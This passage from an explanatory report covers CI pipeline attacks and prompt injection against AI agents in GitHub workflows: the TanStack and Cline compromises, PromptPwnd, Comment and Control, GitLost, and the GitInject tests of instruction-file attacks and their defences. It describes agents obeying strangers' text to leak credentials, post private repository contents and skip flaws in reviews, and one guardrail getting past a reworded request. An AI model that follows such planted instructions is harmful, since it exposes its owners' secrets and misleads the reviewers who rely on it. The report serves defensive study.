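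The Ultralytics attack in December 2024 used a poisoned cache. On 11 May 2026, an attacker exploited the same weakness in compromising TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attacker used a pwn request to run code in a pull_request_target workflow and poison the shared cache. TanStack's release workflow later restored the poisoned files, and the malicious code took a publishing token from the runner's memory. The attacker then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, which took six minutes according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

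The release workflow got the short-lived token through OpenID Connect (OIDC), which lets a job prove its identity instead of storing a permanent password. This normally makes stolen credentials much less useful. It didn't help here because the malicious code was already inside the workflow entitled to the token. As the blog saltdata points out, the attacker didn't need to phish a maintainer's password or steal a long-lived token.

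### The 2026 cache restriction

About six weeks later, on 26 June, GitHub closed this route by default. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a run now gets read-only access to the cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's context and cache. The restriction covers pull_request_target, workflows triggered by comments, and the privileged half of a two-stage workflow.

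These runs can still restore packages from the cache, so most are as fast as before. If a run tries to save files to the cache, GitHub blocks the save and logs a warning, but the job continues. Runs started by pushes, schedules and several other events that outsiders can't trigger can still write to the default branch's cache. Ordinary pull_request runs can still save to their separate caches.

Projects that used an untrusted run to fill the cache now need a separate workflow, for example one triggered by a push, to save the files. Some projects had already found an alternative. Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, had used the privileged trigger pull_request_target to share two-gigabyte images between pull requests' runs. It switched to a component that stores the images as artifacts, which let it remove the trigger.

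GitHub's restriction controls which runs can write to the cache, much as its rule for forks controls which runs get secrets. Because it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious file, it is more reliable than a scan of the cache would be, but it doesn't stop every attack. A workflow can opt out by explicitly asking for write access, which brings back the original risk. A run with a trusted trigger can also save a poisoned cache if it has executed something malicious, such as a compromised package, because GitHub still doesn't verify the contents.

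Anyone who can open a pull request can still read the caches of the branch it targets, so GitHub tells projects never to store passwords or tokens in them.

The date library's volunteers could further protect their publishing key by not restoring a cache in the release workflow. GitHub says a job should be able to download or rebuild cached files if the cache is missing, so the release would take longer but should still work. The volunteers would still have to trust the packages they download, but a file left in the cache by an earlier run could no longer reach the key.

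## What went wrong when AI agents joined these pipelines?

Maintainers have added AI agents to the same pipelines, mostly to sort new issues and review pull requests. Between December 2025 and July 2026, four public disclosures described how a stranger's text could make such an agent harm the project that ran it. Three were demonstrations by researchers. The fourth, at the AI company Cline, ended with somebody publishing an unauthorised version of its software.

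### PromptPwnd: an issue sorter that held keys

Google develops its terminal-based coding agent, Gemini CLI, in a public repository. One of the repository's workflows used a Gemini model to sort new issues for the maintainers. The security company Aikido examined this workflow in 2025, and Daelman's *PromptPwnd* explains what was wrong with it.

The agent read each issue's title and body, which a stranger could write. It had a key for Gemini, an access token for Google's cloud services and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. Google had allowed it only a few commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but it could still publish information by editing a public issue. Aikido submitted an issue containing instructions, and the agent copied its own credentials into the issue's text.

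Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so Google lost nothing. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

The workflow stored the title and body in environment variables, which is the standard fix for workflow injection. But it then put the same text into the model's prompt, where environment variables offer no protection.

Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this pattern. It confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows it found, and some of those run only for collaborators. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the problem.

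Two popular components, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action, were safer by default because they refuse to run unless the person who triggers them has write access. Maintainers can switch this check off. Aikido found that when they did so for Claude, a stranger who could start the workflow could almost always obtain a privileged token, even if the workflow left the stranger's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Codex was exposed only if maintainers also weakened a second setting.

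### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, the same month as Aikido's warning, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says they had switched off the write-access check and let Claude run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore start Claude by opening an issue, and the workflow put the issue's title straight into the prompt.

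The maintainers had restricted the run's GitHub token so that it could write to issues but only read the code. The only other secret the run could access directly was the Claude API key. But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published a nightly test version of Cline. A stranger who got the agent to run code could poison that cache and use it to get the nightly workflow's publishing credentials.

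Those credentials were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish the version that everyone installs. Adnan Khan, one of the two researchers who had obtained credentials from PyTorch's runners, found the flaw in late December. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie tokens to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, Cline used one package for both its nightly and ordinary releases.

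Khan confirmed the prompt injection on a copy of the repository and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tried three more times to reach the company, once by messaging its chief executive, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

Cline also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check its work showed no active tokens because the exposed one wasn't listed there. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials for Cline, and Khan forwarded the message. Cline answered the next day that it had revoked every old token. It later admitted that it should have investigated more carefully.

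At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's computer. StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline's legitimate releases come with a signed record that links the package to its source code, but this one had none. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the token.

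Cline called the change benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the tool was identical to the previous version. It also says that its editor extensions were never affected, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* notes that the company found no evidence that user data was exposed. But nobody had agreed to install a second agent, and the person with the token could have shipped something much worse.

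It is less certain how that person got the token. Khan noticed nightly runs that had failed between 31 January and 3 February, with signs typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the first step to an issue opened on Cline's repository on 27 January, with a prompt injection in its title. Khan says he never tested the attack on Cline's own repository, so a real attacker was probably responsible. If so, the break-in came almost two weeks before Khan published anything about the vulnerability, while his report to Cline was still unanswered.

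Cline stopped using the cache in the workflows that handle release credentials. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also changed its npm publishing to support OIDC, which uses short-lived tokens. A stolen short-lived token would have expired by 17 February. But short-lived tokens might not have stopped an attacker who published immediately from inside the release workflow, as TanStack's attacker did in May, so removing the cache was the more important fix.

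### Comment and Control: one weakness at three vendors

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described three demonstration attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The name *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) is a play on "command and control", the infrastructure attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. GitHub served that purpose in these attacks, because the agent read the attacker's instructions there and posted the stolen credentials there. Guan found the first flaw alone and worked on the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

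Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It put each pull request's title into Claude's prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools and let Claude's process inherit every environment variable in the job, including the Anthropic key and the GitHub token. Guan wrote a title that made Claude report those credentials as a security finding, which the workflow posted as a comment.

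A stranger could do this only in projects that made secrets available to pull requests from forks, for example through pull_request_target.

Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps maintainers with issues, read an issue's title, body and comments. In the researchers' test, it posted its own API key as a public comment despite safety instructions in its prompt.

GitHub's Copilot agent works on an issue only after somebody assigns the issue to it, and then opens a pull request with its solution. The researchers hid their instructions in an HTML comment, as the attacker in the September 2026 campaign against workflows later did. A maintainer who read the issue in a browser would have seen only an innocent request and might well have assigned it to the agent.

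GitHub had also built three protections around Copilot to stop it from leaking credentials, and none of them worked in the test. A filter removed sensitive variables from the commands Copilot ran, but the programs around those commands still held the credentials. A scanner checked Copilot's changes for secrets, but it recognised them only in their usual form. A firewall limited where Copilot could send data, but it had to allow GitHub, where Copilot delivers its work.

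Anthropic paid Guan's team $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the one command Guan used to find the credentials. Guan objected that other commands could do the same thing, though Guan had not attempted a full bypass of the fix, and thought Anthropic should have allowed only the tools that a review needs. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added more warnings to the prompt but didn't change the agent's tools.

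GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's code to show that the filter existed to prevent this exposure. GitHub then described it as an "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the companies had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number by the time Guan went public. Guan knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and without an advisory they had no particular reason to upgrade.

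Guan and the Johns Hopkins researchers then looked for the same weakness on a larger scale. The academic paper, also called *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, involving 15 widely used components. The researchers' tool found these workflows exploitable, but the figure is not a count of actual attacks. They consider a workflow hijackable if a stranger's text enters the prompt, credentials are available while the agent runs, and the agent can read and disclose them.

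Some of the maintainers had tried to prevent this. In one Gemini workflow, the prompt labelled the stranger's text as untrusted, and the agent could use only a short list of commands. The agent still disclosed a credential in the researchers' test. Google has since fixed that workflow.

Fendley and colleagues also consider workflows that only a maintainer can start. These are still at risk from hidden text, and from a stranger who posts something harmless and changes it after the maintainer has looked. GitHub Security Lab warned about such late changes in 2021, when it told projects not to rely on a "safe to test" label.

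### GitLost: a public comment with private contents

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, available since February 2026, let maintainers describe a task in ordinary language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out inside GitHub Actions. On 6 July, the security company Noma published a way to make such an agent reveal private files. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

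In the public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. Noma owned all the repositories, so no outside organisation lost any data.

Copilot's guardrails identified the request as improper when the researchers made it on its own. But a small change in wording got the agent to comply, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

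In this case, the agent used only permissions the maintainers had given it, and nobody stole a credential. It was allowed to read the private repository and comment in the public one. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi blames the combination. An organisation may have a good reason to let an agent read several repositories for context, but if the agent also takes requests from a public page, anyone who can write on that page can ask it for what is in those repositories.

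SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma told GitHub about the problem first and published with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* adds that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw and that Noma thought no change to the code could fix it. In its security guidance, GitHub had already told maintainers to give these agents as few permissions as possible.

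### Old mistakes with a new way in

Anyone who had run a CI system would have recognized much of this. The table compares the six agents with three mistakes that projects had made before.

| Agent | Secrets or private data within reach | Run that an outsider could start | Influence carried through a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's issue triage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cline's issue triage | Only the key for Claude and a limited token | Yes | Yes |
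| Claude Code Security Review | Yes, if the project supplied them | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Yes | No, a maintainer had to assign the issue | No |
| Noma's test workflow | Private repositories | Yes, through automatic assignment | No |

The most common mistake with AI agents was to let a job read untrusted input while it had access to secrets, which is also the mistake behind pwn requests. GitHub's rule for forks would have prevented most of the harm if it had covered issues and comments as well as code.

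The write-access check in Claude Code Action is the same test that Travis CI and Jenkins used to decide whom to trust. It would have kept strangers from starting Cline's agent, but it would not have helped with Copilot, where a trustworthy person started the run on text written by someone untrustworthy. Who wrote the text mattered less in older systems, because a maintainer who labelled or assigned an issue did not usually cause a machine to act on its text.

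TanStack's attacker also used a shared cache, three months after the Cline attack, but began with a pwn request. Khan wrote of the Cline attack that its "individual components of this attack are not new." GitHub's cache restriction of June 2026 should now block the shared-cache route in both cases, however the attacker gained influence over the earlier run.

The method of attack was new, though. Pwn requests and workflow injection both depend on coding errors that a reviewer or a scanner can find and correct. Guan writes that the text injected into an agent's input "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process." Google's triage workflow, for example, had guarded against workflow injection but was still open to attack because its agent had to read the issue to sort it.

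If the date library's volunteers asked an agent to triage their issues, they would have no faulty line to remove. They could take away its credentials or tools, but it would have to read issues to do the job. They also might not be able to remove every way it could leak information, because an agent that answers questions has to be able to post comments, and anything it can read might end up in one.

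### Was it misconfiguration?

The vendors can reasonably argue that their customers caused some of this. Strangers could start Cline's agent only because Cline had switched off a check, and Cline also allowed the agent to run shell commands. Khan advised removing those commands from the triage workflow, which needed little more than the ability to read files and use GitHub. Noma's workflow also had more access than it needed to answer a public question.

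Anthropic warns in its documentation that its security reviewer "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. This rules out the pull requests for which a public project would most want a security review. Anthropic also recommends requiring a maintainer to approve workflow runs for all outside contributors, but that requirement does not cover pull_request_target runs, in which an agent with access to the project's secrets is most likely to read an outsider's pull request title.

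Misconfiguration explains the other cases less well. Google's own team had set up the Gemini triage workflow. The maintainer in the Copilot demonstration only assigned an issue to an agent built to work on issues, and GitHub traced the leak to Copilot's design. GitHub had also intended its guardrails to stop an agent from doing what Noma's agent did, whatever its permissions.

The problem that Fendley and colleagues counted resembles the one with pull_request_target, where thousands of projects used a risky trigger and GitHub eventually changed the default. If 4,174 workflows have the same weakness, better documentation alone is unlikely to fix them. Claude Code Action's write-access check is a default that protects people who never read the documentation. But an agent that triages issues only for people with write access is not much use to a public project, and maintainers will turn such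 a check off when it blocks the job they want done, as Cline's did.

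## What do live tests show about which text an agent obeys?

Once a stranger can start an agent, the outcome depends on whether the agent treats the stranger's text as information or as instructions. In tests on real workflows, most models refused requests in a pull request's description but followed the same requests in an instruction file included in the pull request.

### Attacks on throwaway repositories

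Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source framework, to run these tests. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a workflow that uses an AI agent, and opens a pull request or issue containing an attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers owned all the repositories and paid for the models, so no outside project was at risk.

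The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The study was about projects whose agents respond to outsiders automatically, so no maintainer approved the runs first. Some attacks were meant to make the agent publish a credential or list the owner's private repositories, and others to mislead a code review or run up the owner's bill. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model.

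Software could check most outcomes, for example by searching a comment for a credential. When an attack aimed to make the agent leave a flaw out of its review, there was no such text to search for, so a language model judged the result. The researchers reviewed every verdict they reported.

### The same request in two places

The table shows how many of the researchers' attacks on each model succeeded. It leaves out the attacks on the owner's bill and on Cline's workflow.

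| Model | From a pull request's description or an issue | From an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

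Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) refused all instructions in descriptions and issues but followed those in both instruction files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack.

In the clearest comparison, the researchers tried to get Google's agent to disclose the key it uses to call Gemini. When they asked for the key in a pull request's description, none of the three Gemini models disclosed it in any of the five runs. When they put the same request in GEMINI.md, the agent's instruction file, all three disclosed it every time.

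The attack on code reviews was a form of judgment manipulation that needed no credentials. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should comment on. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude raised only unrelated points and described the flawed part as sound.

Even Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 were vulnerable to the attack that runs up the owner's bill, which only requires the agent to do a lot of work. It cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request with Claude, and $0.32 even when the model refused, because it still had to process the text. These sums are small, but the attacker pays nothing and can open many pull requests, as the cryptocurrency miners did.

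### Why the file has the owner's authority

Coding agents generally follow instruction files, even when doing so doesn't help. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents followed these files closely and explored and tested more as a result. This raised costs by more than 20% and generally lowered the success rate.

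*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. A project without one is still vulnerable to the attack, because a stranger's pull request can add the file.

The merge commit brings the stranger's version of the file to the runner, and the harness loads it as the owners' guidance before the agent reads the change it is supposed to review. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the model can refuse a request in a description, but the harness controls whether the file is loaded. Once the model receives the text, it can't tell that a stranger wrote it.

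Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 received the file with the same authority and still resisted. A model can therefore reject instructions because of their content, even without information about who wrote them. The experiment doesn't show whether capability, training or the vendor's instructions explains their resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most capable Gemini model in the test and followed both files, so a maintainer can't assume that a newer model will resist. An instruction meant to mislead a review may also be harder to recognise than one meant to steal a key, since a real owner could have good reasons to tell a reviewer to skip part of the code.

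This is indirect poisoned pipeline execution using natural-language instructions. The instruction file changes what the run does while the workflow file stays the same, as the altered Maven files did in the attack Robert Patrick reported. The instruction-file attack works even when the workflow never builds or runs the outsider's code and so seems to treat the pull request as passive data.

The researchers argue that this weakens the usual advice to use the ordinary pull_request trigger, because the agent has privileges even when the stranger's code doesn't. They tested the Claude and Codex review workflows with that trigger. But GitHub's restrictions on forks normally withhold the key an agent needs to call its model, so these attacks are mainly a danger to public projects that have loosened those restrictions. Projects that want an agent to review every outsider's change have a strong reason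 to loosen them, and the researchers call pull_request_target the natural configuration for such projects. They tested the Gemini workflow with pull_request_target because stealing the Gemini key depended on that trigger.

An earlier study, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), put malicious instructions into the rule files of two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks got the agent to run the intended commands, depending on the tool, model and project. The researchers had let the agents run commands without asking, and the models date from 2025. In their scenario, a developer imports somebody else's rules into a project, whereas in GitInject nobody on the project has accepted the file.

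### Other platforms and simulated tests

The weakness exists wherever a harness loads instruction files from a stranger's branch, not only on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tried two of the attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One attack targeted a token and the other a review. When placed in an instruction file, both succeeded in all five runs on each platform.

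Requests in the description failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the request for the token succeeded all five times, and the attempt to mislead the review succeeded once. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't examine it closely enough to be sure. They wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

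Testing on real platforms is slow, so researchers often use simulators, which imitate the agent's tools in software. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs of the same 69 cases. In the live runs, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14 successful attacks and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14.

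The simulators missed attacks because they didn't reproduce everything on a real runner, such as the token that GitHub's checkout component saves to disk. They also left out protections, such as a sandbox that hides credentials from the agent's commands. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo (79.7% of cases against 73.9%) only by predicting that every attack would fail.

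Live testing also ruled out an attack that looked serious. A language model had suggested a way to trick an agent that repairs failed builds into changing a release. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but from an outsider's fork the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks before running. Examining only the model and the wording of the attack would not have revealed this.

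### What each defence costs

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. To measure how much each defence reduced the agents' usefulness, they also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
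| Stop the checkout step from saving the token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| No saved token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three measures plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

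Turning off the saved token takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. The researchers recommend it for every project that uses the checkout component, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the Gemini key.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that relied on shell commands, but also prevented the agent from completing a task that needed them. It didn't prevent the misled reviews, because an agent can leave something out of a review without using a tool. Forbidding the agent to merge changes didn't prevent them either, because it only limits what the agent can do with a wrong verdict, and a maintainer may still act on that verdict.

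Removing all Markdown files removes the stranger's instructions, since files such as CLAUDE.md are written in Markdown, but it also removes documentation that the agent may have to review. Protecting only CLAUDE.md would often be too narrow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found 2,388 repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and in 1,540 of them CLAUDE.md just pointed to AGENTS.md. A Markdown filter would also miss the custom commands or tools that some agents accept in other formats, though Isbarov and colleagues didn't test those as a route for attack. Vendors decide which files an agent loads, so a project that blocks a fixed list may have to update it after each new version of the agent.

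The author filter has the best security result because the researchers designed all nine attacks to come from people outside the trusted list, and the filter doesn't run the agent for them. It wouldn't help against a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. With the filter, the agent completed four of the five ordinary tasks, but a public project that wanted an agent mainly to review newcomers' changes would lose most of the benefit.

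For a project that does want those reviews, the researchers recommend the three measures without the author filter. This leaves two possible attacks, the one on the owner's bill and a misleading pull request description. The researchers didn't score maintainer approval, which blocks an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run. If the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same permissions.

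If the date library's volunteers adopted all three measures and kept their publishing key away from the review agent, the instruction file in the stranger's pull request would have no effect. The volunteers would still have to read the change themselves, because the pull request's description could mislead the agent.

### What five runs leave open

The uniform results are less certain than they look. By the researchers' calculation, an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate of up to 43%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 57%. They also used a fixed text for each attack. To test whether the exact wording mattered, they had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for both instruction files and descriptions. All the paraphrases in instruction files worked, and all those in descriptions failed. This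 makes it less likely that the results depended on the exact wording, but a person who studies each refusal and tries something new would be a harder test than paraphrases.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a web page or a pull request's description. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

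Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. So a model can refuse one fixed attack five times in a row and still fail against about one attempt in 200 when people keep trying. This matters for public projects because attackers can post in bulk, as the person behind the September 2026 campaign did.

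Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% against agents that used other tools such as email. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because the coding scenarios used records of real sessions, which resemble the models' safety training more closely. When they retested 44 of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, those attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a score based on old, easy attacks can make a strong model look safer than it is.

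Attackers in the competition had some advantages. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had switched off the vendors' extra filters. But each attacker had to succeed in a single message. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often attacks succeed against real projects. The researchers concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them.

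### Newer models

Vendors have since replaced all the models in both studies, and the newer ones resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, attacks in a Gray Swan test had a success rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a web browser.

Results still vary widely with the test. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic measured prompt injection against Opus 4.8 in four settings, and that the results differed by about a factor of ten. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat, but higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger's text reaches an agent in CI.

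These scores don't show how a newer model would treat an instruction file from an unmerged branch. In GitInject, most models that rejected instructions in a description still followed those in the file. A low average can also hide a single attack that works most of the time. Willison (2026) reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack that succeeds 80% of the time against Claude Code running Opus 5, even with the protective mode that Anthropic had recently made the default.

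## Can an agent decide what to obey by who wrote it?

Even newer models sometimes obey a stranger's text, so a project may not want to let the model decide what to obey. CI services already had another method, which was to look up who sent the material. GitHub records the author of every issue, comment and pull request, and AI agent vendors have built checks that use this record. Some control who can start an agent, and others control whose text it reads once it is running.

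### Who can start the agent

Most vendors use write access to decide whom to trust, as Travis CI and Jenkins did. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks Claude Code Action makes before Claude starts. On issue and pull request events, the person who triggered the run must have write access to the repository. On every event, the account must belong to a human or be a bot the maintainers have listed. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes the same write-access rule for Codex, and GitHub's *Application card* describes it for Copilot's cloud agent.

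Google leaves more to the maintainers. Its *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* recommends that a maintainer start each review deliberately, and not on forks. Projects that process only trusted people's material can set a variable that tells Gemini CLI to trust the files it is working on, while projects that process strangers' material should restrict the workflow before setting the same variable. The variable only records the maintainers' decision, so the workflow itself has to check who is trusted. *Gemini Dispatch*, a workflow for Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, automatically reviews new pull requests only if they don't come from a fork. It accepts commands in comments only from the project's owners, members and collaborators.

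Maintainers can relax all these checks.

| Agent | How maintainers open it to outsiders | Whose text it reads by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | List users without write access, or allow everyone | Comments from anyone |
| Codex Action | List extra users, or allow everyone | Whatever the workflow puts in the prompt |
| Gemini CLI Action | Change the conditions in the workflow file | Whatever the workflow supplies |
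| Copilot automations | Turn off the setting that requires write access | Comments only from people with write access |

Copilot automations are tasks that GitHub's agent carries out on a schedule or after an event, such as a new issue. Since August, a comment can also start one (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the automations are available only in private and internal repositories, where few strangers can post.

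Anthropic's *Security* guide for Claude Code Action calls the setting that lets users without write access trigger the agent a significant risk. It recommends the setting only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels issues. It also warns that the action doesn't check the permissions of bots that maintainers have allowed. Anyone can create a GitHub App, so a public project that allows all bots may let in anyone who creates one. Opening an agent to everyone can also be expensive, because strangers can use the project's AI quota for their own work.

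### Whose text the agent reads

Suppose one of the date library's volunteers asks Claude to summarise an issue on which thirty strangers have commented. The run starts because the volunteer has write access, and Claude receives the strangers' comments by default. Claude Code Action removes hidden text such as HTML comments, and the volunteers can list the users whose comments Claude may read. But a volunteer who knows only about the write-access check could easily think strangers can't influence the run.

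No person triggers a scheduled run, so Claude Code Action skips the write-access check. One of Anthropic's examples summarises a project's commits and open issues every day, and on a public project strangers will have written many of those issues. The example gives Claude only two tools, one for listing commits and one for listing issues, and puts the summary in the run's log. The strangers' text could do much more harm if a maintainer added a tool for editing issues.

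GitHub Agentic Workflows have the most detailed rules about reading. GitHub calls them integrity filtering. When the agent requests something from GitHub, a gateway (a program between the agent and GitHub) assigns each item a level and removes anything below the project's minimum before the model sees it. The levels are:

- **merged**: merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them
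- **approved**: material from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, pull requests that don't come from forks, and everything in private repositories
- **unapproved**: material from other contributors, including first-time contributors
- **none**: material from anyone else, including people with no recorded relationship to the project
- **blocked**: material from accounts that the maintainers have blocked, which the agent never sees

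Public repositories have a default minimum of "approved". Maintainers can raise a particular outsider or a single issue to that level, for instance by adding a label they have chosen for this purpose. They can also turn on a feature that lets them endorse an item with a thumbs-up or a heart. This is convenient, but maintainers often use a thumbs-up just to agree with a bug report and may not be thinking about its effect on an agent.

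A label also has the weakness that GitHub Security Lab described in "safe to test" labels, because an author can edit an issue after a maintainer has approved it. GitHub's published rules include nothing that lowers the issue's level after such an edit.

The check on who starts a run has to be consistent with the check on what the run reads. Claude Code Action can start when someone labels an issue. It checks that person's write access and leaves out comments posted after the trigger, so that nobody can add text once the run has permission. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports that in version 1.0.185 the two checks relied on different events. As a result, someone with GitHub's triage role, which allows managing issues but not changing code, could get text into a run that had tools for changing the repository. Each check was reasonable on its own, but the bug was rated high severity, at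 7.5 out of 10.

### The ranking inside the model

AI companies also train models to rank text by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The model trains on examples where passages of different rank conflict, and it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. By default, it gives no authority to quoted text, attached files or tool results. Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (those who build something with Claude), then to users. It says Claude should treat instructions in documents or tool results as information.

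In CI, the maintainers who write the workflow have roughly the operator's role. If a stranger's comment reaches the model as a tool result, then under both companies' rules the model should not follow instructions in that comment.

But the hierarchy ranks the parts of the model's input, and the workflow determines which part a stranger's text goes into. Isbarov and colleagues note that a pull request's description has the authority of a user's message when a workflow pastes it into the prompt. A maintainer's comment that the agent looks up with a tool has less authority, even though GitHub identifies the maintainer as its author.

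Instruction files show that whether an agent obeys an instruction can depend on where it appears. Claude Code Action's prompt told Claude to "always read and follow" the instruction file CLAUDE.md. In 14 paired comparisons, Isbarov and colleagues took models that had obeyed a malicious instruction file and put the same instruction in a pull request's description. The instruction failed there in ten of the comparisons.

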